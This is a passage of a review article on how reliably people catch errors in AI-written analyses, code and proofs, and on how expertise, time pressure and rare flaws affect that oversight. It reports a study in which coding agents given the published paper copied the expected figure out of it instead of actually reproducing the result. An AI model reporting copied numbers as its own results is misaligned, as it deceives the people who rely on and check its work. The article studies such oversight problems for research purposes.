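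The team also spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, according to its summary in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. It found that both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent. This helps explain why the papers were weak, but the original authors did not need to know it to reject them.

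### Sign errors and machine-checked proofs

Unlike a paper about an experiment, a mathematical proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse), as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). A reader who follows every line can in principle find such an error without any logs.

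Reading 722 manuscripts closely would take an enormous amount of expert time, so nobody could have checked all the arguments within a day. The three withdrawals in that time therefore don't establish an error rate for the collection or a detection rate for its readers.

A program can do much of this work if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. It checks that each step follows from the ones before it, so a wrong sign that breaks the argument makes the check fail. About 45% of the OpenAI papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers of those papers can concentrate on whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the text, since the program will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. For the other papers, someone still has to follow the argument line by line.

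## How well do people find errors in data analyses done by a model?

Someone who asks a model to analyse data can usually see the code and the data as well as the answer, unlike a reader who has only a finished paper. In a small study of this situation, analysts who knew the answer might be wrong noticed a problem in 28 of 39 checks of flawed analyses. In a much larger experiment, teams of researchers had the code and data behind published papers written by people, and on average they found only about 15% of the known errors. Some of the teams used AI.

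### A program that runs and gives the wrong mean

Suppose an online shop asks a model for the average value of the orders it delivered in May. One table lists each order and its value, and another lists each parcel and the month it arrived. The model writes this program:

```python
merged = orders.merge(parcels, on="order_id")
may = merged[merged["month"] == "May"]
print(may["value"].mean())
```

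The first line joins the two tables by order number, the second keeps the May deliveries, and the third prints the mean. The shop delivered four orders in May, but order 104 went out in three parcels. The join creates one row per parcel, so it counts that order three times.

| Order | Value, counted once | Values after the join |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | £20 | £20 |
| 102 | £30 | £30 |
| 103 | £40 | £40 |
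| 104 | £110 | £110, £110, £110 |
| **Total** | £200 in 4 rows | £420 in 6 rows |
| **Mean** | **£50** | **£70** |

The program runs without an error message, and £70 is a believable average for orders worth between £20 and £110. A person reading the code sees the right month, the right calculation and a join on the right column. Nothing in the three lines shows that an order can have several parcels, so the reader has to think of that possibility.

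A person looking at the joined table can see that order 104 appears three times. With 40,000 orders, the repetition would be much harder to spot by eye, but they could still find it by comparing the number of rows before and after the join. They would then need to find the cause in the code and keep only one row per order before taking the mean.

This kind of mistake also occurs in published research. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta et al., 2025) lists a wrongly specified join among the major errors that researchers found in social science papers. The paper notes that this mistake duplicates entries without causing an error when the program runs.

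### Analysts checking a model's answers

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 people with data analysis experience check the work of Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs Python programs. The researchers gave the tool questions that data scientists had written about real datasets, and selected ten of its analyses, eight wrong and two correct. The errors were natural, but the researchers looked for questions the tool got wrong, so the share of wrong analyses doesn't show how often the tool fails.

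Each participant checked between one and four analyses in about 40 minutes. For each analysis, they had a description of its goal, the tool's explanation and code, the original data, and tables of the intermediate results. They had first practised on a flawed analysis, which the researchers included to make them vigilant, so they knew the analyses could contain errors.

Gu and colleagues studied how people check analyses and do not report a detection rate. But they list the steps of all 52 checks, and the results below count the checks in which someone noticed a possible problem.

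| What was wrong with the analysis | Analysts who noticed an issue |
|---|---|
| Left out the "Nivea Men" brand when ranking Nivea products | 4 of 4 |
| Ignored correct television frequencies stored in other columns | 4 of 4 |
| Mistook a column that marked the year 2021 for hotels' 2021 rankings | 5 of 6 |
| Left bad budget figures in a calculation of films' returns | 4 of 5 |
| Filtered flights in the wrong order and counted bookings as flights | 4 of 5 |
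| Used the lowest single fare instead of the lowest average fare | 3 of 6 |
| Counted units returned instead of different products returned | 2 of 4 |
| Calculated percentages within each genre instead of each language | 2 of 5 |
| **All flawed analyses** | **28 of 39 (72%)** |
| **The two correct analyses** | **6 of 13 (46%)** |

The 72% is an upper limit on the detection rate, because some participants may have noticed something other than the real error, or noticed the error and then decided it was not one. Participants reached a verdict in 27 of the 28 cases where they noticed an issue, but the researchers used the same label for confirming an error and for ruling one out, and they do not say how many verdicts were right. In 10 of the other 11 cases, participants reached a verdict without noticing any issue, so they presumably accepted a flawed analysis. In the remaining case, the participant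 ran out of time or could not decide.

Participants also raised concerns about nearly half of the correct analyses. If every concern counted as an alarm, d′ would be only about 0.7, a modest ability to tell flawed analyses from correct ones. Participants probably dropped some of these concerns after a closer look, so d′ for their final verdicts could be higher. The sample is also very small.

Participants seem to have noticed more easily when the tool misunderstood the data than when it misunderstood the question. They noticed an issue in 13 of 14 checks of the three analyses that misread or overlooked data, but in only 5 of 10 checks of the two that misread the question. For example, the tool calculated the lowest single fare when the question was about average fares. The lowest fare is a sensible thing to calculate and nothing in the data contradicts it, so the checker has to remember the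 question to notice the mistake.

Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the tool's explanation clearly stated its assumptions. One stated assumption in the hotel analysis was that the "2021" column held that year's rankings, and participants could check whether this was true.

### Checking the procedure and checking the data

Gu and colleagues distinguish between checking an analysis's procedure, to find out what the AI did, and checking its data, to find out whether the values make sense. The distinction depends on the person's goal, so opening a table to confirm that a filter worked counts as checking the procedure.

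Participants began with the procedure in 41 of the 52 checks. Of the 39 checks of flawed analyses, 31 began with the procedure, and participants found an issue in 24 of them. The other eight began with the data, and participants found an issue in four. These results do not show that starting with the procedure works better, because participants chose their own approach and eight checks are too few for a comparison.

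Most of the participants who found an issue through the procedure were also looking at data. Of the 28, six first noticed the issue from the explanation or code alone, 18 while following the procedure with the data tables as support, and four while mainly looking at the data.

When participants suspected an error, they often checked the data. One noticed that the tool had not considered Nivea Men, then filtered the original table to look at individual products. Another thought 2,800 flights seemed a lot for one day and went back to see how the tool had counted them. General knowledge also helped one participant, who spotted *Jurassic World* in what was supposed to be a list of Bollywood films.

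Looking at the data does not help much if the checker takes their expectations from the AI. One participant examined the original orders but worked out what the answer should look like from the tool's explanation and code. The result matched, so the participant accepted a count of units as a count of products.

Simple checks can also raise false suspicions. One participant compared the number of rows in a joined table with a quick mental estimate and thought something was wrong. The same check would expose the shop's mistake, but here the analysis was correct. The question was which actor had worked most often with the same director, so a film with several actors should appear in several rows. The checker has to know whether the question calls for repeated rows.

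These participants did much better than the reviewers in the medical trials, who found a quarter to a third of the planted errors. But the participants had an easier task, because they knew there might be an error and each analysis was short. The researchers also answered questions about the data and prompted silent participants to keep describing what they were doing, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work. But the participants did not know the datasets beforehand, and analysts checking answers about their own data might notice more.

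### The AI Replication Games

In the AI Replication Games, researchers checked longer analyses, all written by people. The organisers wanted to know whether AI helps with checking published research. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results from seven events in 2024, with 288 researchers in 103 teams.

Each team received a published social science paper with its code and data. The organisers gave every team up to seven hours and told it to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two extra tests of the findings. They used 12 papers in which earlier checks had found natural errors that were not yet public.

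The organisers randomly assigned the teams to three ways of working. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to give the material to ChatGPT and work through its answers, without reading the paper, code or data themselves. The AI-led teams' results mostly measure what ChatGPT could do in 2024.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
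|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error is one that could in theory affect the claims being tested, for instance by changing a main variable. In a study of terrorism, the researchers recorded zero attacks for some European countries in years when their source did not cover those countries. A study of housing discrimination treated different spellings of a city's name as different cities. Both programs ran, and a checker would have to know what the data meant to see either problem.

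Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted teams, while the difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance. The gap in major errors may depend on particular papers or software. In the 2025 working paper, Brodeur and colleagues found it only among teams using Stata, a statistics program. In the final version, human-only teams using Stata again stand out from all other teams.

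Overreliance on ChatGPT might explain why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors, but the evidence is inconsistent. The working paper reported that AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found more errors. In the final version, Brodeur and colleagues report that teams that used it more found more errors, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The error counts also changed between versions, with human-only teams ahead on minor errors in the working paper and AI-assisted teams ahead in the final version.

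The counts in the table do not show how many errors each team could have found, so Brodeur and colleagues also calculated the share of known errors that teams missed, which averaged 85%. Their estimates of the differences between groups imply detection rates of very roughly 22% for human-only teams, 18% for AI-assisted teams and 7% for AI-led teams. The gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams could be due to chance. All three groups reported similar numbers of false errors.

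Even the human-only teams therefore did no better than the medical reviewers, though the teams had the code and data and knew there were errors to find. One likely reason is the amount of material. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 112 social science papers that other researchers had already checked, with an average of 142 files per paper. The teams also had two other tasks, could leave early, and became co-authors of the study whatever their results. A journal employee who checks code for a living might find more.

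### Reproducing a number is different from finding an error

A team can reproduce a paper's results and still miss errors in them, because running the same faulty code on the same data gives the same wrong answer, just as the shop's program would print £70 every time. In the Games, nearly all the human-only teams reproduced the chosen results but missed most of the known errors.

Hu and colleagues describe an example from the housing discrimination study. Its code grouped people recorded as "white" with those recorded as "other", and the main findings changed significantly when other researchers corrected the error. Someone who only compared the program's output with the published table would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

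Newer AI agents are much better at reproducing results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers, with no human help. Claude Code completed 93% of the tasks correctly and Codex 62%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 37% for AI-led teams in 2024, though the comparison is still rough because the papers were different.

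This test does not measure whether the agents can find errors in the code. Apart from ten tasks with missing data or code, Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that came out the same in three manual runs, so an agent could get full marks by running a faulty program as written.

On the ten impossible tasks, the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Claude Code recognised this every time when it had only the available files, but only 63% of the time when it also had the published paper. When agents had the paper, they tended to copy the expected number from it. Someone who saw only that the numbers matched could wrongly conclude that the agent had run the analysis.

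*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new code from a paper's account of its methods, compares the output with the published table and revises the code to get a closer match. If the shop had published its mistaken £70 average, a correct program would give £50 and get a low score. The system might then revise the program until it made the same mistake.

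However, the system also reports how each attempt differs from the paper, and the first report could help a person find the error. Kubota and colleagues consider such informative failures part of the system's value. They demonstrate the system on only one sociology paper.

A mismatch may not be the agent's fault. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) attributes most of the remaining mismatches it examined to information the original researchers had not released or to inconsistencies in the published numbers. When the published numbers are inconsistent, the mismatch is evidence of a flaw in the paper, but someone has to investigate the mismatch to learn that.

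The test by Hu and colleagues comes closer to measuring error detection. Agents read each paper, examined its code and data, and rated its reproducibility from 1 to 4, where a 2 meant minor inconsistencies or errors in the code. The best existing agent gave the right rating for 21% of the papers, and an agent the researchers built did so for 37%. Rating every paper a 4 would have been right for 43%. These agents are now outdated, and a newer one might do far better. A correct rating also does not prove that an agent found the right error, because the test did not require it to name one.

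None of these tests of agents measures how well people check the agents' work. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. One of its experiments had only 20 runs per condition, so the paper treats the interaction patterns between conditions as exploratory. More reliable results would still not show what share of errors people catch, because a person can also improve an analysis by giving better instructions at the start.

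## Does expertise help people find flaws, and does relying on AI wear it away?

Knowing about a particular kind of flaw seems to help people find it. Years of experience predict this less well, though the studies that compared experienced and inexperienced people were small or measured something other than finding flaws. Better evidence shows that people understand a program less well when AI writes it for them, and some evidence suggests that they learn less from the work. No study has yet followed the same reviewers of code or papers for long enough to show whether relying on AI makes them worse at finding flaws.

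### Three kinds of expertise

Expertise can mean general programming experience, knowledge of a particular type of flaw, or familiarity with the code being checked, and a person can have any one of these without the others. Suppose a website pastes whatever visitors type into a database query. A programmer might notice the danger because they have written software for 15 years and read code carefully, because they know about SQL injection, or because they know this website and remember that the text comes from a public search box.

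Researchers usually record years of experience, which are easy to ask about. But the survey by Oh and colleagues suggested that knowledge of the particular flaw may matter more. That knowledge is not always enough, since the security specialists in their lab experiment accepted flaws they knew about. The effect of familiarity with the code or field is the hardest to judge, because few studies have varied it separately.

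### Adopting AI-written JavaScript

*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) tested whether expertise affects how much AI-written code programmers adopt. The 173 participants first spent up to ten minutes trying to solve a short JavaScript problem themselves. They then saw a solution by ChatGPT, with or without explanatory comments, and could use all, some or none of it to revise their own. The study measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled ChatGPT's.

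Programmers adopted more of the code when it had comments (p = 0.027). Those with more expertise adopted slightly less, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Comments had about the same effect on experts and novices. Judging by the paper's test statistics, comments and expertise together explain about 5% of the variation in adoption.

ChatGPT's solutions were all correct, so adopting them was sensible for anyone, and the experiment could not test whether experts were better at rejecting faulty ones. The expertise score combined general programming experience, JavaScript skill and familiarity with the problem's topic, so the experiment cannot show what each contributed. The score did not cover knowledge of common flaws. Three quarters of the participants had at most five years' programming experience, so the sample included few veterans.

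Comments could still matter when code is wrong. A language model may write a comment that correctly describes what the code should do, but the code below it may do something else. The comment might reassure the reader, or it might help them notice the mismatch, much as clearly stated assumptions helped the analysts in the study by Gu and colleagues.

### Novice reviewers at ICML

An experiment at the 2020 ICML conference seems to show that novices can review papers as well as experienced researchers. For *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2021), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues recruited volunteers, nearly all of them students or recent graduates of five leading US universities. The researchers invited the best 52 of the 134 who completed a trial review of an unpublished paper to review for the conference. Only 12% of the 52 met the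 publication and reviewing requirements that ICML set for other volunteers.

Senior reviewers rated every review as failing to meet expectations (1), meeting them (2) or exceeding them (3), without knowing which reviewers were the novices. The novices' reviews averaged 2.26 and the main pool's averaged 2.08. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the researchers had chosen these novices as the best 39% based on their trial reviews, and then gave them a mentor and extra reminders. The novices also reviewed three papers each on average, compared with 5.4 in the main pool, and their papers matched their interests better. Familiarity with the topic may therefore have made up for some of the experience they lacked. The effect of mentoring may also be temporary, like that of the training in Schroter's trial at the BMJ.

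The ratings do not measure what share of the errors reviewers found. The conference did not define quality, and the novices' reviews were about two thirds longer, which may have made them look more thorough. A senior reviewer who has missed an error can also rate a review highly when it misses the same error. Several researchers whose papers were used in the trial said that the volunteers had found errors or important typos, but nobody had a list of all the errors in the papers.

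Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers could check technical details while senior ones judge a paper's wider importance. That would leave much of the search for flaws to the least experienced reviewers. It might work well, since they may have more time and patience, but a test with planted errors would be a better basis for deciding than these ratings.

### Fifteen engineers in three cohorts

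*From Preventive to Reactive* comes closer to measuring whether experience helps people find flaws. It divides 15 professional engineers into those who started work before AI tools were widely available, those who adopted the tools early in their careers, and those who have always had them. After an interview about security, 14 of them did a programming task of their choice with Gemini.

One task was to let users of a website update their profiles, and another was to set up a new project. The third was to fix a program that saved every uploaded file in the same temporary place, so two people uploading at once could get each other's files. The instructions did not mention security.

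| Started work | Engineers observed | Caught an unstated security flaw | Examples of what they checked or controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 6 | 1 | Read code before running it; reviewed changes one at a time; asked Gemini about remaining security concerns |
| 2022–2023 | 4 | 1 | Tested by hand; stopped the AI changing files; checked who could edit a profile |
| 2024 or later | 4 | 0 | Set rules for code style and error handling; looked for passwords stored as plain text |

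Some of these examples are habits the engineers described in the interviews but did not always follow in the session. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to Gemini, although they had just been discussing it. Twelve either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

The engineer who found a flaw in the profile task had about a year and a half of experience. She noticed that Gemini's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other successful engineer asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and its answer mentioned a possible attack that overloads the server, which he admitted he had not thought of.

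*From Preventive to Reactive* concludes that cohort did not reliably predict performance, and that specific knowledge and habits of checking mattered more. The two successes fit that explanation but can't establish it. If engineers who have always had AI would catch a quarter of such flaws, four of them would still catch none about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Even if they would catch half, all four would miss about 6% of the time.

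The engineers also chose different tasks, so they did not all face the same flaws. No one had more than five years' experience, so the study offers little evidence about how someone with 20 years' experience would compare with a beginner. The cohorts may overlap, because three engineers classed as having started before 2022 had only two or three years' experience when the study took place, in late 2025 and early 2026.

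### Bainbridge's ironies

If expertise helps people find flaws, relying on AI could gradually remove the practice that builds that expertise. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the human operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

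Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators may also be unable to judge the machine's decisions. If the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than people do, it is unclear how a person should decide which of its decisions to accept.

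Taking over is difficult too. Physical skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. Operators who have never run the plant by hand may not acquire that knowledge at all, because it develops through practice and seeing what works. Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

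An operator usually has to take over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would lack them. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on simulators. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

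A programmer reviewing code can stop, reread a line or run a test, so the limits of attention may matter less than they do for someone watching dials. The argument about skill applies more easily to code review. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that spotting a plausible-looking bug can take more seniority than writing the same function. It raises particular concern about freelancers, who lack the employer-funded training and code-review culture that help staff engineers develop their judgement.

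Bainbridge's argument leads to three predictions about programmers. People who let AI write a program should know less about that program, beginners who rely on AI should learn less, and experienced people who stop practising should lose skills. Experiments have tested the first two, but not the third.

### Understanding code that AI wrote

*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 students, researchers and professional developers to do two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes each, one with AI and one without. After each task, a language model wrote questions about the participant's own code, such as where it did a certain calculation or why they chose a particular approach. The researchers discarded poor questions and marked the answers by hand, without knowing whether the participant had used AI. Participants could look at their code while answering.

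With AI, participants completed far more of the task, scoring a median of 84 out of 100 compared with 35 without it. But they understood the result less well, giving a median of 87.5% correct answers with AI and 100% without it. After allowing for differences such as program length, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1 to 11).

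The loss was much larger on a task where AI was especially helpful. Master's students who used AI to write tests for an existing program answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who wrote the tests without it. Only 12 students had this pair of tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain.

More years of programming experience were associated with better answers, but the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

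*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with an AI coding agent. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, while others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students then answered questions about their code, mostly without being able to see it. The agent group built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions.

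Students who had done well on a background quiz understood their code better in both groups. In the agent group, however, their games were not noticeably better than other students', so a teacher or manager who looked only at the finished program would find it hard to tell who was qualified to check it. Students who pasted in their requests or accepted edits automatically understood less, though they may have been less interested in the task.

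Neither experiment gives a detection rate. One task set by Martin-Lopez and colleagues included four bugs to find and repair, but the researchers counted this towards the task-completion score. People who do not know what their program does will presumably miss some of its flaws, but it is unknown how many more they miss when their comprehension score is 6 points lower.

### Learning to debug with AI

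Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o for explanations or complete answers. The others could search the web but not use AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

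The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this gap as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could identify and explain errors in code. These questions are the nearest thing in any of these experiments to a test of finding flaws. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare the types of question, so this result is more tentative than the overall one. The likely explanation is that people without AI had more practice with errors. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. A common mistake with Trio looks like this:

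```python
async def greet():
    trio.sleep(2)
    print("Hello")
```

The program should wait two seconds before printing "Hello", but it prints immediately because the second line is missing `await` at the start. Python gives a warning, and someone who has had to work out what it means will probably notice when `await` is missing from code that an AI writes later. If the AI supplies the correct line from the start, the programmer may never learn why `await` is there.

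Quiz scores in the AI group varied with how people used the assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts and resolved errors themselves averaged 65%. The four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Two people had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious or capable participants may have asked better questions.

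An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found that beginners who had trained with a code generator did as well on later tasks without AI as those who had trained without one. A week later, those who had used it did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their training included changing code by hand, which may have given them the practice that the heaviest AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment missed. The effect of AI on learning probably depends a good deal on how much of the work people still do themselves.

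### Following the same checkers over time

Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which lasted about an hour, shows that people learned less about something new, but not that experienced programmers lose what they already know. In a survey of practitioners for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% named loss of skills as a challenge, and the same share named reduced understanding of AI-generated code. But people may misjudge their own abilities, and the survey did not test them.

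Reviewing AI-written code could also make people better at finding flaws. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' comments, proposes that reviewers improve with practice, provided they review in depth. It quotes one practitioner who thinks such reviewing develops "a critical eye for subtle bugs". Bainbridge's reasoning implies that this improvement would require feedback. A reviewer who approves a flawed change may not hear about the flaw for months, if ever, and so may learn little from the mistake.

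The closest thing to a long-term study is Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao infers AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. The results are consistent with some people using AI to support their practice and others using it instead of practicing. But the study is about solving problems, not checking someone else's solution.

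*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and records of AI use, which cover far more people, do not show what those people learned. The paper does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning at scale.

A direct test would have the same reviewers check code with planted flaws twice, with a year or two of ordinary work in between. The second set would need new flaws of similar difficulty, and both sets would need some correct code to measure false alarms. Researchers could compare people who relied heavily on AI with people who did not. Randomly assigning programmers to work without AI for years would be impractical, so researchers would also need to record how skilled each person was at the start and how much code they still wrote and debugged themselves.

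## How do time limits, review load and rare flaws affect detection?

People often blame missed flaws on reviewers being busy, but most of the evidence for this is indirect. In a medical experiment, time pressure made experts rely more on an AI's advice, but it did not increase how often that advice led them to make errors. People who search images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare, and the same may be true of people who search code for flaws. Records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, show how often people comment on AI-written changes and approve them, but not how many flaws they miss.

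### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Some genetic tests on tumours are unreliable if too few cells in the tissue sample are cancerous, so a pathologist first estimates the percentage that are. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. The experts worked alone at first, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI's mistakes were natural flaws because they came from a working image-recognition model, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

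An estimate of the share of cancerous cells counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true share, because one type of DNA test needs at least 25%. For example, if the true share is 20%, an expert working alone might estimate 20%, then change it to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40%. The study counts this as automation bias because the AI's mistake turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

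Automation bias occurred in 38 of the 560 estimates that experts made with the AI, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, good advice turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The rate of automation bias was the same with and without the time pressure of a countdown, at 19 cases in 280 estimates each, but a study of this size could easily have missed a difference of about 4 percentage points in either direction.

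The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it is not a false-acceptance rate. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right. However, no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency in a task on which experts often disagree.

Time pressure may have made the mistakes larger. In the 38 cases, the experts' answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. But the errors varied so much that, with only 19 cases in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance.

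There is firmer evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert had moved towards the AI's estimate:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The expert in the example moved 10 points and ended up 10 points from the AI's figure, so their reliance was 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it (p < 0.01). In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a further analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that the weight of the AI's figure in the final estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

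Relying on the AI often made sense. Experts working alone were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2, so they were slightly more accurate with the AI and a countdown than with neither. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the AI round always came second.

Estimating a percentage at a glance differs greatly from following the logic of a program, so these results may not apply to code. Some automation studies cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure makes people rely on a machine more, while others found that it makes them rely on it less. None of the experiments on code or papers described so far randomly gave some checkers less time than others. Some studies, such as Wen and colleagues' study of people judging a language model's answers, limit everyone's time, so they can't show what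 the same people would have found with more.

### Why people miss rare targets

Experiments also differ from everyday work in how common the flaws are. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching for a target missed it 7% of the time when half of the searches contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises this result and later studies that found the same pattern, called the low-prevalence effect, in many other kinds of search.

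Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists who read breast X-rays missed 30% of cancers in their clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common. In North American breast screening, about three or four women in every thousand have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas half of the images in a typical laboratory search contain a target.

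The low-prevalence effect seems to come mainly from a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that no target was present, but their d′, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. Attention may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to wandering thoughts.

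A made-up example shows how a change of threshold could affect code review. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 judges 1,000 changes.

| | 500 flawed changes | 10 flawed changes, same threshold | 10 flawed changes, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes rejected | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Correct changes rejected | 79 of 500 | 157 of 990 | 23 of 990 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 84% | 5% | 18% |

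If the reviewer keeps the same threshold when flaws are rare, 19 out of 20 rejections are false alarms, and colleagues will soon complain. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but lowers the detection rate from 84% to 50%. An experiment in which half of the changes are flawed would measure a detection rate of 84%, even though the same person catches only 50% of flaws at work, where flaws are rare.

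### Does this apply to code?

The low-prevalence effect may occur in code review, but no study cited here has tested this. If it does, it would matter most for experiments whose participants expected to find flaws. For instance, most of the analyses checked in the study by Gu and colleagues were flawed. The unwarned reviewers in the medical trials saw at most three test papers, so they probably judged them with the expectations from their normal work.

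The effect could well be weaker in code review than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, and they warn that experiments with such feedback may overstate it. Code reviewers seldom find out immediately whether they were right. In some tasks without feedback, the effect even reverses, and people start to count borderline cases as targets when targets become rare. Participants in simple laboratory searches may also get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" button, and someone reading a program is less likely to form such a habit.

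Flaws in AI-written code may be too common for rarity to affect detection much. In BaxBench, attackers could exploit about half of the working programs. But a reviewer at a company with good tests and a newer model might see a serious vulnerability only once in several hundred changes.

If models improve and flaws become rarer, reviewers may miss a larger share of them even as fewer flaws get through overall. Wolfe's miss rates were 7% when half of the searches contained a target and 30% when 1% did. At those rates, people miss a target in 3.5% of all searches in the first case (0.5 × 7%) and 0.3% in the second (0.01 × 30%). A falling detection rate would therefore not by itself mean that more flawed code was getting past reviewers.

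Teams could try to counter the low-prevalence effect by planting flaws in some of the changes under review and promptly telling reviewers what they missed. In visual search, short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets afterwards. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as difficult to reduce.

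### Who reviews the agents' pull requests?

AI coding agents can submit changes faster than people can read them, and many of these changes have no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. It also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in projects that had both.

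| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 39% | 71% | 65% |
| *Of those reviewed:* only by AI agents | 59% | 58% | 53% |
| *Of those reviewed:* only by people | 10% | 8% | 25% |
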